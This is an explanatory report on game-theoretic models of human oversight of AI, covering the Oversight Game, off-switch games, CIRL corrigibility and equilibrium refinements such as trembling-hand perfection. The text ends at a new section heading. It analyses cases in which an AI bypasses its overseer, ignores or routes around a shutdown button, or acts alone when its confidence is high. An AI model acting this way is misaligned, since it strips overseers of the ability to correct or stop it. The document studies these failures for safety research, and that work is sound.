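# Which human-AI interaction equilibria survive small specification errors

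## What does it mean for cooperation to survive a small error?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what several parties do. Since the mid-2010s, AI safety researchers have used it to model the relationship between an AI system and its overseer, the human or human-run process that can check, correct or switch off the AI. In these models, the AI and the overseer are players, each with a set of choices and a stake in the result. Safe cooperation is one pattern they may settle into. Game theorists call a pattern an equilibrium if neither player gains by breaking it alone.

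Any such model is slightly wrong. The designers guess at what the overseer's time is worth, and they assume that both sides carry out the choices they intend and know what the other side knows. Specification error is the gap between the game the designers analysed and the one the players are in. Economists worked on this problem long before anyone applied game theory to AI. Starting with two papers by Reinhard Selten in 1965 and 1975, they developed refinements, which are tests that discard equilibria failing some standard of robustness or credibility. An equilibrium might fail, for instance, because it makes sense only if nobody ever chooses an action by mistake. Papers on AI oversight seldom include these tests, so applying them mostly means redoing the calculations for a published model.

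### Two players, four outcomes

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds a choice about deference to a pretrained AI agent without changing how the agent already behaves. In this report, deference means the AI chooses to wait for the overseer's decision when it could act alone. At each step, the agent proposes an action, then chooses either to *play* (go ahead) or to *ask* (defer to the human). At the same time, without seeing the AI's choice, the human chooses either to *trust*, which lets the proposal through, or to *oversee*, which means being ready to replace the action or shut the system down. The human cannot override an AI that plays, so an intervention happens only when the AI asks and the human oversees.

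The first experiment uses a gridworld, a simulated floor of 10 by 12 squares. The agent learned to reach a goal along dirt corridors. Lava was then laid across the corridors in three places, so the learned route ran straight through it. Both players receive the same reward, which subtracts 50 for an unsafe action, 0.1 when the AI asks, 0.1 when the human oversees, and 0.05 for every step.

If the gridworld is reduced to one square, the last before the lava, the whole game fits into a small table. The reward formula and the numbers are Overman and Bayati's, but the reduction is not. It leaves out everything after the one decision and assumes that an intervention always averts the harm. It also drops the step penalty, which is the same for all four outcomes and so cannot affect anyone's choice.

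| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | −50 | −50.1 |
| **AI asks** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Each entry is a payoff, which the players try to maximize. When the AI asks and the human oversees, the only losses are the penalties for asking and overseeing. In the other three cells, the agent walks into the lava. The mismatches are slightly worse than play/trust because one player takes a penalty for a precaution that does nothing without the other's. Both players receive the same payoff, so neither can gain from the other's loss. This is called a common-payoff game, or team game.

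A strategy is a player's rule for choosing an action. It can be a single action or a mixed strategy, which gives each action a probability. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the other player's strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which every player is playing a best response.

Ask/oversee passes that check easily. The payoff drops from −0.2 to −50.1 if the AI switches to play while the human keeps overseeing, or if the human switches to trust while the AI keeps asking. Either player would lose by switching alone, so this is a strict equilibrium. The margin, which is the loss from a player's best deviation, is 49.9.

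Play/trust also passes this test. Suppose both players are heading for the lava and only the AI switches, to asking. The human is trusting, so the proposal goes through, and the payoff falls from −50 to −50.1. If only the human switches, to overseeing, the AI is still playing, so there is nothing to override, and the payoff again falls to −50.1. Because each player would lose 0.1 by switching alone, play/trust is also a strict equilibrium, but its margin is about one five-hundredth of the other equilibrium's and the harm happens every time.

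A third equilibrium uses mixed strategies: the AI asks with probability 0.002, and the human oversees with probability 0.002. These probabilities make each player indifferent between their two actions. The payoff is slightly below −50, so in practice this equilibrium also amounts to walking into the lava.

The bad equilibrium, play/trust, exists in the full gridworld as well as in the smaller game. If the human trusts on every square, the agent follows its old route whatever the AI does. Asking can then only lower the AI's payoff, so its best response is to play everywhere. Likewise, if the AI always plays, the human's best response is to trust everywhere. Raising the penalty from 50 to 5,000 doesn't help. The margin of play/trust stays at 0.1 because a player changing strategy alone still incurs the penalty.

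On a square with no lava nearby, play/trust is the right behaviour. The payoffs there are 0 for play/trust, −0.1 for a mismatch and −0.2 for ask/oversee, so play/trust is the only equilibrium. Beside the lava, this habit sustains itself even though it is suited only to safe squares. Overman and Bayati set out to model this sort of failure, in which people come to trust an agent more than they should even though the agent never works against them.

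### What the guarantees leave open

Overman and Bayati prove several results about their game, all of them compatible with play/trust. One applies to potential games, in which each player's gain from changing its action equals the change in one shared function, the potential. (A common-payoff game is the simplest case, with the payoff itself as the potential.) Under a further condition, which every common-payoff game meets, the human cannot lose when the AI gains by switching from ask to play. In the table, if the human trusts and the AI switches from ask to play, each player's payoff rises from −50.1 to −50, as the theorem requires, but the agent still ends up in the lava.

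Another theorem shows that a safe pair of strategies with the least possible oversight exists, and that it is an equilibrium if players consider only safe deviations. Play/trust is not a safe pair, so the theorem does not apply to it. A further result assumes a large enough penalty and applies to strategies that maximise the shared payoff over all possibilities. Ask/oversee is one of these, though not every equilibrium has to be.

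Their training method is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, but not any particular one. In their gridworld runs it reached a pattern with no violations, though the guarantee would also have allowed the other outcome. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, writes that convergence to a Nash equilibrium is "not a performance claim", and illustrates this with a textbook case. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other football. Going together to either is an equilibrium, and gives 2 points to the one who prefers it and 1 to the other. In a mixed equilibrium they often miss each other, and each gets only two thirds of a point on average.

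Small choices in the model also affect how firmly the bad equilibrium holds. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, also removes the changing states from the Oversight Game, but applies the oversight penalty only when the AI asks and the human oversees. Under that rule, the table's payoff for play/oversee becomes −50, the same as for play/trust. The human then loses nothing by switching to oversee, so play/trust is still a Nash equilibrium but no longer a strict one. A designer could easily get wrong whether an overseer's attention lowers the payoff when the AI doesn't ask.

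### Errors in action, in reward and in belief

The simplest specification error is a slip in action, in which a player means to do one thing and does another. For example, a tired overseer clicks "approve" on a request she meant to stop. Game theorists call a small probability of an unintended action a tremble, and Garrido-Merchán interprets it as the execution noise that engineers already worry about. This noise is measurable in trained systems. When Overman and Bayati fine-tuned language models to play both roles in simulated office and household tasks, the model in the AI's role asked first at 97.9 to 100 percent of risky steps, depending on the training run. In the worst run, it went ahead without asking at about one risky step in fifty.

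With an error in reward, everyone acts as intended but the payoffs in the table are wrong. Perhaps attention lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.3 instead of 0.1, or training has given the AI a slight preference for finishing quickly. Balcan and Braverman (2010), in *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games*, note that payoffs in a model are usually estimates. Two companies deciding whether to enter a market, for example, cannot know next year's oil price. They argue that if a small correction to the estimates produces entirely different equilibria, the analysis may reveal little about how the real players will behave.

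An error in belief is harder to see, because the actions and payoffs may both be right. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, but the operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30 percent. For her a safe grab is worth 430 and a hazardous one −840, so she values the proposal at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840, or 49. Stopping the grab would give her zero, so she would trust the robot even if it asked. The robot anticipates this and, since asking would lower its payoff without changing her decision, goes ahead and topples the rack. She would have overseen the robot and stopped the grab, avoiding the loss of 840, if she had put the chance of a hazard above 34 percent, four percentage points higher than her estimate.

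If the operator had taken a request as a sign that the robot had found something wrong, she would have stopped the grab regardless of her prior estimate. Designers who assumed that she would interpret requests this way, or that she could see what the robot sees, would have analysed a game in which the robot asks and the operator steps in.

Beliefs about beliefs also matter. An overseer may know the stakes exactly and still doubt whether the AI knows them, or whether the AI knows that she does. *Refinements and Higher Order Beliefs* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) surveys what happens to equilibria under such doubts. In its framework, a player nearly always has the payoffs in the table, but with a small probability is a type that takes one action regardless. If these probabilities are independent across players, the framework reproduces Selten's trembles, so slips in action are a special case of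 uncertainty about the other player. If the probabilities can be correlated, and players with identical payoffs can hold different beliefs, many more equilibria can fail. Some strict equilibria, which survive all the usual refinements, then disappear under arbitrarily small doubts, even in games with no other equilibrium. A large margin in the payoff table therefore does not in general protect against errors in belief, although ask/oversee, which needs very little confidence in the other side, is safe from them in one sense.

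### Persistence, exclusivity and small loss

Cooperation persists in this sense if every game close enough to the one the designers analysed has some equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour. Kajii and Morris define robustness this way and contrast it with a more lenient standard, under which an equilibrium passes if at least one sequence of vanishing errors supports it, even if other sequences would not. Selten's original test is of the lenient type. The stricter standard is more useful to a designer who does not know which error will occur, because it requires every small error to be harmless.

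Persistence guarantees that safe cooperation remains possible, but not that the players will cooperate. If every payoff in the oversight table is wrong by up to 0.01 in either direction, ask/oversee is still a strict equilibrium in every resulting game. So is play/trust, because an error that size cannot overturn even a margin of 0.1. The difference between the two outcomes remains close to 49.8.

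A designer who wants to rule out the lava needs exclusivity, which requires every equilibrium of every nearby game to behave like the cooperative one. This is strictly stronger than requiring each nearby game to have at least one cooperative equilibrium. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so if all of a nearby game's equilibria are cooperative, at least one cooperative equilibrium exists. The table shows that a game can have a cooperative equilibrium without all its equilibria being cooperative.

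Balcan and Braverman's stability condition comes close to exclusivity but doesn't require it. They call a game stable if, whenever each payoff moves by at most some small amount, every equilibrium of the altered game lies close to *some* equilibrium of the original. By that measure the oversight table is very stable. With payoff errors of up to 0.01, the two strict equilibria do not move, and the probabilities in the mixed one shift by about 0.0004. But the equilibria that persist include the harmful ones. Balcan and Braverman contrast their condition with an earlier one from Awasthi and colleagues, which requires all approximate equilibria to cluster around a single equilibrium. The oversight table fails that test, and Balcan and Braverman note that most familiar games do too. Even if a game passed, its single equilibrium might not be the safe one.

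Some designers may care more about damage than about behaviour. For them, cooperation survives if the human ends up at most slightly worse off than in the safe equilibrium of the game as analysed. This criterion, small loss, can hold when persistence fails. Suppose a puddle replaces the lava, with a penalty of 0.11 and the same two costs of 0.1. Ask/oversee has a payoff of −0.2 and a mismatch has a payoff of −0.21, so ask/oversee is a strict equilibrium by 0.01. If the true penalty is 0.09, a mismatch has a payoff of −0.19, so each player would rather drop their precaution, and the only equilibrium left is play/trust. The error of 0.02 eliminates the cooperative equilibrium but leaves the human better off, at −0.09 instead of −0.2.

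The puddle also shows that an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a little by changing only their own strategy, need not have an exact equilibrium near it. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) makes the same point in general form. A theorem in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) establishes that if two games' payoffs differ by at most some amount everywhere, an exact equilibrium of one is an approximate equilibrium of the other, in which no player can gain more than twice that amount. Players who kept asking and overseeing beside the puddle would each forgo 0.01, well within the limit of 0.04, but no exact equilibrium resembles their behavior.

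Such theorems limit what one player could gain by moving alone, not how much harm the human suffers. At play/trust beside the lava, that gain is zero, yet the human is 49.8 below the safe outcome. Overman and Bayati's own bound for imperfectly shared rewards doesn't limit total harm either. It caps what the human can lose when the AI benefits from switching from ask to play, taking the human's prior behaviour as given, so a human who was already trusting has little left to lose from the switch.

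A small change in behaviour can also cause a large loss. Suppose the AI always asks, and the human means to oversee but trusts by mistake one time in a hundred. Ask/oversee is still what both players intend and still their best choice, but the expected payoff falls from −0.2 to about −0.7. With a penalty of 50,000, which might be chosen for an irreversible harm, the same error rate lowers the payoff to about −500. The heavier penalty makes the equilibrium far harder to dislodge by widening the margin of ask/oversee a thousandfold, but it also increases the loss from each remaining mistake by the same factor.

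## When does an AI still defer if the human makes mistakes?

Beside the lava, the AI has a reason to ask because the human can prevent a harm that both players know about. Overman and Bayati note that their game does not require the AI to be uncertain about what the human wants. In the older model that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *The Off-Switch Game*, that uncertainty is the AI's only reason to defer. They were responding to the argument that a machine with almost any goal has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off.

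### Why an uncertain AI waits

The AI moves first. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the AI off. The action is worth U to the human, which may be negative, and shutdown is worth zero. The human knows U, while the AI has only a probability distribution over it. Both players receive the human's payoff, so this is a common-payoff game.

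Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the AI's incentive to defer by a quantity they call Δ (delta), the expected payoff from waiting minus the expected payoff from the better of the other two choices:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here E is the average over the AI's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. When Δ is positive, it is the AI's margin.

A rational human allows the action when U is at least zero and stops it otherwise. Waiting therefore keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with zero. The gain from waiting is the expected harm the human prevents, when compared with acting at once, and the expected benefit she allows, when compared with switching off. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts, so it is never negative, and it is positive if the AI thinks the action might be good but might also be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues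 compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

The argument works only if the human's choice depends on U. If the switch went off at random, waiting would give the AI a mixture of U and zero, which is never better than the larger of the two.

Δ shrinks quickly as the AI becomes more certain. Suppose the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1, and the human never errs. Δ is about 0.083 when the standard deviation is 1, 0.0042 when it is 0.5, and 0.000002 when it is 0.25. At complete certainty Δ is zero, because the AI already knows what the human will decide. It is then indifferent between waiting and doing what she would have chosen, so any chance that she will choose wrongly makes waiting the worse option.

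Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove a similar result for a game in which the human first sends the AI a list of preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The AI uses the list to estimate her utility, then chooses whether to defer. If messages also carry a utility penalty, an AI with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. In their 1,000 simulated games, with 30 noisy preferences in each, an AI that kept only its best estimate of the human's utility never deferred. AIs using any of three methods that also tracked the uncertainty in the estimate did defer, and they made similar decisions.

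### How many mistakes deference can absorb

Human overseers make mistakes, and sometimes an AI should take this into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch, because it has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a very poor judge of whether to stop it.

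They model milder error with a Boltzmann human, who allows an action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)). When β is close to zero, she almost always chooses correctly. As β grows, her choices approach a coin toss. At any given β she errs most often when little is at stake. If the AI's belief is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where π′(U) is how steeply her probability of approval rises with U, and C is the event that she overrides the AI's best guess. The first term is large when the AI is uncertain and her choices track the value of the action. The second is what her overrides would lose on average if they had nothing to do with U. Deference survives while the first term is larger.

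In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) replace the bell curve and the Boltzmann formula with a p-rational human, who picks the better option with probability p and the worse one otherwise. They represent her as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite payoffs, which lets them use standard game theory. Benavoli and colleagues object that a human who tries to minimise her own utility is counterintuitive. This is a reasonable objection to the psychology, but it does not change the arithmetic, because with only two options every mistake means taking the worse one.

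An example with illustrative numbers, using Wängberg's formula for the value of waiting, shows how large errors can be before the AI stops deferring. An action is worth +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected payoff of 2.8 − 1.8, or 1. If the human errs at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting has an expected payoff of 2.8(1 − e) − 1.8e, or 2.8 − 4.6e. If a faulty reward function also gives the AI a bonus b for bypassing the human, the AI defers as long as 2.8 − 4.6e is at least 1 + b, which simplifies to 4.6e + b ≤ 1.8.

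The second column of numbers repeats the calculation for a more confident AI, which gives the good outcome a probability of 0.99.

| | Good outcome 70% likely | Good outcome 99% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from acting at once (without the bonus) | 1.00 | 3.90 |
| Payoff from waiting, if the human never errs | 2.80 | 3.96 |
| Condition for deferring | 4.6e + b ≤ 1.8 | 4.02e + b ≤ 0.06 |
| Highest tolerated error rate, with no bonus | 39% | 1.5% |
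| Highest tolerated bonus, with no errors | 1.8 | 0.06 |

The two columns have the same stakes and the same human, and differ only in the AI's confidence. Greater confidence reduces the human error rate the AI tolerates from 39 percent to 1.5 percent. The more confident AI expects to be right so often that the human has few errors to correct, while nearly any mistake she makes would spoil a good action.

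Wängberg and colleagues also allow the error rate to differ between good and bad actions. Let v be the rate at which the human stops good actions and w the rate at which she allows bad ones. With no bonus, the confident AI defers only if 3.96v + 0.06w ≤ 0.06. It would bypass an overseer who stopped 2 percent of good actions, even if she never allowed a bad one. An overseer who approved everything would satisfy the condition exactly, so the AI would lose nothing by waiting for her. High deference is therefore weak evidence of good oversight.

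Boltzmann errors give much the same result. In the first column, deference survives until β reaches about 10.8, where the human stops 41 percent of good actions and allows 36 percent of bad ones. In the second, deference ends at a β of about 0.96, where the human stops only 1.5 percent of good actions and allows 0.2 percent of bad ones.

None of this harms the human if the AI's probabilities are right and there is no bonus, because the AI bypasses her only when her mistakes would lose more than her corrections would save. A bonus b can make it bypass her when it shouldn't, but her expected loss is smaller than b. Overconfidence is more dangerous. Suppose the true probability of a good outcome is 0.7, the AI believes it is 0.99, and the human errs 5 percent of the time. The AI acts at once, for an expected payoff of 1, when waiting would have given 2.57.

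### Other costs of asking

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an AI can also misunderstand a human who decides correctly. In one example, an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If a noisy line reversed her answer more than about 1.2 percent of the time, asking would be worse than booking at once, even though Alice made no mistakes.

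Neth also questions whether an AI would value the information. The result about free information assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst case can recommend refusing free information, because it might be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a sophisticated AI would have grounds to doubt its own updating. These arguments remove the guarantee of deference but do not show how often deference would fail.

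*CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes three other assumptions. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the wider family of games in which an AI tries to maximise a human's reward while learning what that reward is. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let humans correct it or switch it off.

Freedman and Gleave first let the game run for 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The AI proposes the bad action and the human tells it to switch off. If it obeys, it gives up 99 more rounds in which it might find the good action, so its best policy is to ignore the order, sit out a round and make another proposal. Giving the human a third reply, "wait", fixes this. She can then reject one proposal without ending the game, so an order to switch off once again means that nothing worthwhile remains.

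The other two assumptions, that the human is rational and that giving feedback takes none of her time, are hard to satisfy together. Long plans are hard to evaluate, so she is likely to make more errors as plans get longer. Asking about one small step at a time keeps errors down but requires many more questions, each of which takes up her time. In the worked example, a penalty c per question is added to the condition, like the bonus, giving 4.6e + b + c ≤ 1.8. The confident AI would stop asking once c exceeded 0.06, and if its confidence were justified, the human would be better off. Freedman and Gleave make a similar point about a household robot that asks whether to shut down before picking up each mug. They also find that the failures in their examples are mostly mild. The AI tends to pause or do something cautious, and is unlikely to carry out the plan that the human has just rejected.

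Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a version of the game where the AI receives a noisy signal of what the human wants. They found that making the AI less certain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to defer. But the human's expected payoff was highest when the AI was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified, and the loss from excess uncertainty grew with the number of actions the AI could choose from.

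Uncertainty also supports deference only while the human is the best source of the missing information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the AI could learn about U elsewhere, it might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts the lack of a better source as a third condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

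### A reward function with the wrong sign

The bonus b distorts the reward without changing which outcomes are good. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a case where a programmer gets a sign wrong. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ describes the human's preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends an action. There is a 90% chance that the AI has the correct reward function. Otherwise, it has 2 + 52θ for the risky action, so it values that action at 2 or 54. The AI does not know that its reward function might be wrong.

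The faulty AI is just as uncertain about θ as the sound one, but its uncertainty no longer makes it defer. Both 2 and 54 are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends and whatever that implies about θ. An AI defers when it thinks the human might know of a reason to choose differently, and the sign error has removed every such reason from its model.

Carey shows that the game has a negative expected value whatever the human does. In 5 percent of games, the AI is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in those games lowers the average by 2.5. If the human always recommends the right action, the sound AI averages 1.5 and the faulty one −24, for an overall value of −1.05. With these payoffs, the chance of a faulty reward function would have to be below about 6 percent for the game to have a positive expected value.

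A shutdown button does not help if the AI is free to decide whether to obey it. The faulty AI treats an order to shut down as more evidence about θ, and no such evidence can change its mind. Carey therefore hard-codes the AI to shut down whenever the human gives the order in a state where the button works. The human can now recommend the safe action every time, and order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky path anyway. This strategy earns 1 with a sound AI and 0 with a faulty one, for an expected value of 0.9.

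The protection lasts until the AI has a path that avoids the state with the button. Its model of the human includes a small probability, below 1 percent, that she gives a random order. By its own faulty calculation, an accidental shutdown would forfeit a large reward, so it takes the detour. The losses of 50 return, and the game again has a negative expected value. (Carey also tries compensating the AI for shutdown so that it is indifferent, which turns out to be fragile as well.)

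In a comment on his post with Freedman, Gleave accepts that this is a real problem but says that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. Carey argues that people need a shutdown button most when other safeguards have failed, so it should not depend on the reward function and the AI's prior beliefs both being free of serious errors. Carey would prefer a small module, simple enough to verify rigorously, that can override the rest of the system. The detour shows that such a module is not enough, since the AI must also have no incentive to avoid or remove it.

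### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

In all the games so far, the human knows what the action is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each player only part of the picture. Their main example is an assistant that writes code to delete files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether its code is compatible with the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and both players receive the same payoff if the code runs:

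| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits. On version 1.0 the human faces an average payoff of −1, so she stops the code. On version 2.0 the average is +2, so she lets it run. The overall expected payoff is 1. The AI can raise this to 1.75 by running legacy code at once and asking only about modern code. Always waiting is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, even though the human is rational, the reward function is correct and the two players want the same thing.

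If the AI's observation adds nothing relevant to the human's, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the AI always defers. The original off-switch game is an example. If instead the human's observation adds nothing to the AI's, there is an optimal pair in which the AI never defers.

Between the extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a second version of the file game, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the human can see only the first digit, the AI's best policy is to wait every time, for an expected payoff of 1. If she can see the full version number, the AI's best policy is to run one type of code immediately and ask about the other, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3. Her extra knowledge lets the two divide the work better, which requires the AI to act alone in some cases.

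Communication has a similarly uneven effect. If the AI in the first file game could tell the human which type of code it had written, she would approve only the two compatible combinations. Always waiting would then have an expected payoff of 2, the most any strategy could achieve. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal whenever the AI can communicate everything it observes. More communication also never lowers the best achievable payoff.

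Giving the AI a limited channel to the human can nevertheless make it defer less. The full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes an AI that observes one of three facts. With only one possible message, and so no way to communicate, the AI does best by always waiting, for an expected payoff of 7.5. With two messages, it can tell the human which of the first two facts holds and act alone when it observes the third, which raises the expected payoff to 9.75. With three messages, it can report every fact, and it does best by always waiting again, for 10.25. On the published payoffs, the two-message policy ties with one in which the AI always waits and uses a single message for two of the facts. The tie disappears if one of the gains from acting on the third fact is 50% larger. Acting alone on that fact is then strictly better with two messages, and always waiting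 remains strictly better with one or three.

Garber and colleagues also study a human who, like Tong's warehouse operator, ignores what a request implies. Giving this human better information can lower the shared payoff, so an AI that could choose what she sees might gain by showing her less.

Garber and colleagues note that even an AI that avoids shutdown only when this raises the human's expected payoff may not follow the strategy people would want, because the payoff function in a model may leave out some of what they care about. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, responds by separating deference from the task. The AI has five separate utility functions, ranked so that no gain in task reward can make up for a loss of deference. Nayebi proves that this produces corrigible behaviour in a single round of the partially observable game. Over many rounds,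 the probability of a safety violation stays bounded even if the AI learns each function with some error and plans imperfectly. This deference does not weaken as the AI becomes more certain, but it can lower the human's expected payoff. In the first file game, an AI that always waited and could not describe its code would give the human an expected payoff of 1, when 1.75 was available.

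## Which oversight equilibria survive slips in action?

In most of the off-switch games, the human's mistakes were part of the model, and the AI knew how often to expect them. Designers may instead analyse a game in which nobody errs, then deploy a system in which people and machines sometimes do. Selten's refinements address this gap by removing equilibria that depend on some action having a probability of exactly zero.

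### Empty threats

His first refinement, subgame perfection, rules out equilibria that depend on threats nobody would carry out. A two-step game in van Damme's survey *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002) has payoffs that fit an oversight example. An AI can wait for approval, which gives the AI 1 and the overseer 3, or it can act alone. If it acts alone, the overseer can shut the system down, which gives both 0, or let the action stand, which gives the AI 3 and the overseer 1.

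Suppose the human threatens to shut the AI down if it acts alone, and the AI believes her. The AI then waits, because waiting gives it a payoff of 1 and being shut down gives it 0, so she never has to carry out the threat. This is a Nash equilibrium, but her threat is a bluff. If the AI had already acted alone, she would leave it running, which gives her 1, rather than shut it down, which gives her 0.

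A subgame is a part of a game that forms a game of its own, starting from a point the players know they have reached. A subgame perfect equilibrium prescribes a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never enter. Garrido-Merchán identifies this requirement with Bellman's principle of optimality in reinforcement learning, under which the best plan must still be best from any state along the way. In the threat game, the only subgame perfect equilibrium has the AI acting alone and the overseer letting it.

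Repetition complicates this verdict. Selten imagined a chain-store owner who faces a possible competitor in each of a fixed number of towns. Fighting a competitor is a loss for her in that town, so she would fight only to deter later ones. In the last town she has no one left to deter, so she won't fight there. Fighting in the town before it therefore can't deter anyone either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town. Most people still expect her to fight early on. In later models, which van Damme surveys, she does if there is a tiny probability that she prefers fighting. While many towns remain, she acts as if she has that preference, and competitors stay out. An overseer who deals with many AI systems in turn could deter them in the same way, so a small doubt about her preferences may lead them to defer even where the exact game rules it out.

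Whether subgame perfection removes play/trust beside the lava depends on when the human chooses. Suppose she sees the AI's request before deciding, and incurs the oversight penalty of 0.1 only if she then oversees. After a request, overseeing gives −0.2 and trusting gives −50.1, so she oversees. The AI can foresee this, so it asks, and play/trust is not subgame perfect.

Overman and Bayati have both players choose at the same time, because a human cannot monitor every decision in real time. The one-square game then has no smaller subgame, so every Nash equilibrium, including play/trust, is subgame perfect. The same is true of Tong's version, where overseeing carries a penalty only if the AI asks. That version has the same payoffs as the game in which the human sees the request first, but play/trust is subgame perfect only in Tong's version.

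How an analyst represents a game can also affect the number of subgames to test. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) applied subgame perfection to diagrams that show which decisions and events depend on which. They often found more subgames in these diagrams than in the usual game tree, so they could rule out more empty threats.

### The trembling hand

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, acknowledged that subgame perfection left problems in the unreached parts of a game. He had called equilibria that met this condition "perfect", but now described that name as premature and gave it to equilibria that passed a stricter test.

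In the new test, a player has a small probability of trembling at every decision, and a tremble can lead to any available action, so every part of the game can be reached. The players know this and choose the best intended actions they can. The analyst finds the equilibria of this noisy game, then shrinks the probabilities of trembling to zero. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of the noisy games for at least one way of shrinking those probabilities. Equivalently, each player's strategy must be a best response to some sequence of ever less noisy versions of the others' strategies.

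Whether play/trust survives slips depends on the penalties for taking precautions. The table compares three versions of the lava square, all with simultaneous choices and a penalty of 50 for the harm.

| Penalties for precautions | AI prefers to ask if the chance of oversight is above | Human prefers to oversee if the chance of a request is above | Is play/trust perfect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | No |
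| 0.1 for asking, and 0.1 for overseeing if the AI asks | 0.002 | 0 | No |
| 0.1 for asking, and 0.1 for overseeing in every case | 0.002 | 0.002 | Yes |

With no penalties, ask/oversee has a payoff of 0 and every other combination has a payoff of −50. Play/trust is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can do better by switching alone. But asking weakly dominates playing, meaning it is never worse and is better whenever the human oversees. If the human oversees by mistake with probability ε, asking has an expected payoff 50ε higher than playing, so play/trust is no longer an equilibrium for any ε above 0.

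The second row follows Tong's rule. Asking now has a drawback, but overseeing weakly dominates trusting. The two give the same result when the AI plays, and overseeing saves 49.9 when the AI asks by mistake. According to van Damme, a perfect equilibrium never uses a weakly dominated strategy, and in a two-player game with simultaneous choices, every equilibrium that avoids such strategies is perfect. Ask/oversee is therefore the only perfect equilibrium under Tong's rule.

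The third row is the original running example. If the human oversees with probability q, asking is worth 50q − 0.1 more than playing, so asking is better only when q is above 0.002. Trembles that shrink to zero eventually fall below that level, so play/trust passes Selten's test. It would also pass if the two penalties were a thousand times smaller. The test removes harmful equilibria that depend on a player being indifferent, but keeps those in which each player would lose even slightly by taking a precaution alone.

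David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced sequential equilibrium in 1982. At every decision, even one they never expect to face, players must have a belief about what has happened so far and choose the best action given that belief. The beliefs must also be ones that vanishing trembles could produce. Stating beliefs explicitly makes it easier to discuss which are reasonable, but the test is weaker. In a game of simultaneous choices, every Nash equilibrium is sequential, so play/trust passes even without penalties. Lawrence Blume and William Zame proved in 1994 that the two tests still agree in almost all games. The exceptions involve exact ties, like those in the table's first row.

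Real slips have a fixed rate, which can matter more than the limit. Suppose each player slips 1 percent of the time and both know it. Even if the human intends to trust, the AI can expect oversight with a probability of 0.01, five times the level at which it prefers to ask. The human's position is the same. Ask/oversee is then the only equilibrium, with an average payoff of about −1.19, so errors large enough to measure remove a harmful equilibrium that vanishing errors leave in place. (Random exploration during training can have a similar effect.)

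Slips by one player are enough to eliminate play/trust. If the AI accidentally asks 1 percent of the time, the human prefers to oversee, even if she never oversees by accident, and the AI then prefers to ask. Play/trust survives only if accidental requests and accidental oversight are both rarer than one in 500. If each happened once in a thousand times, raising the penalty for harm from 50 to 5,000 would help by eliminating play/trust. Its margin would still be 0.1, but the thresholds for both kinds of slip would fall from 0.002 to 0.00002.

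### Whose slips, and which ones

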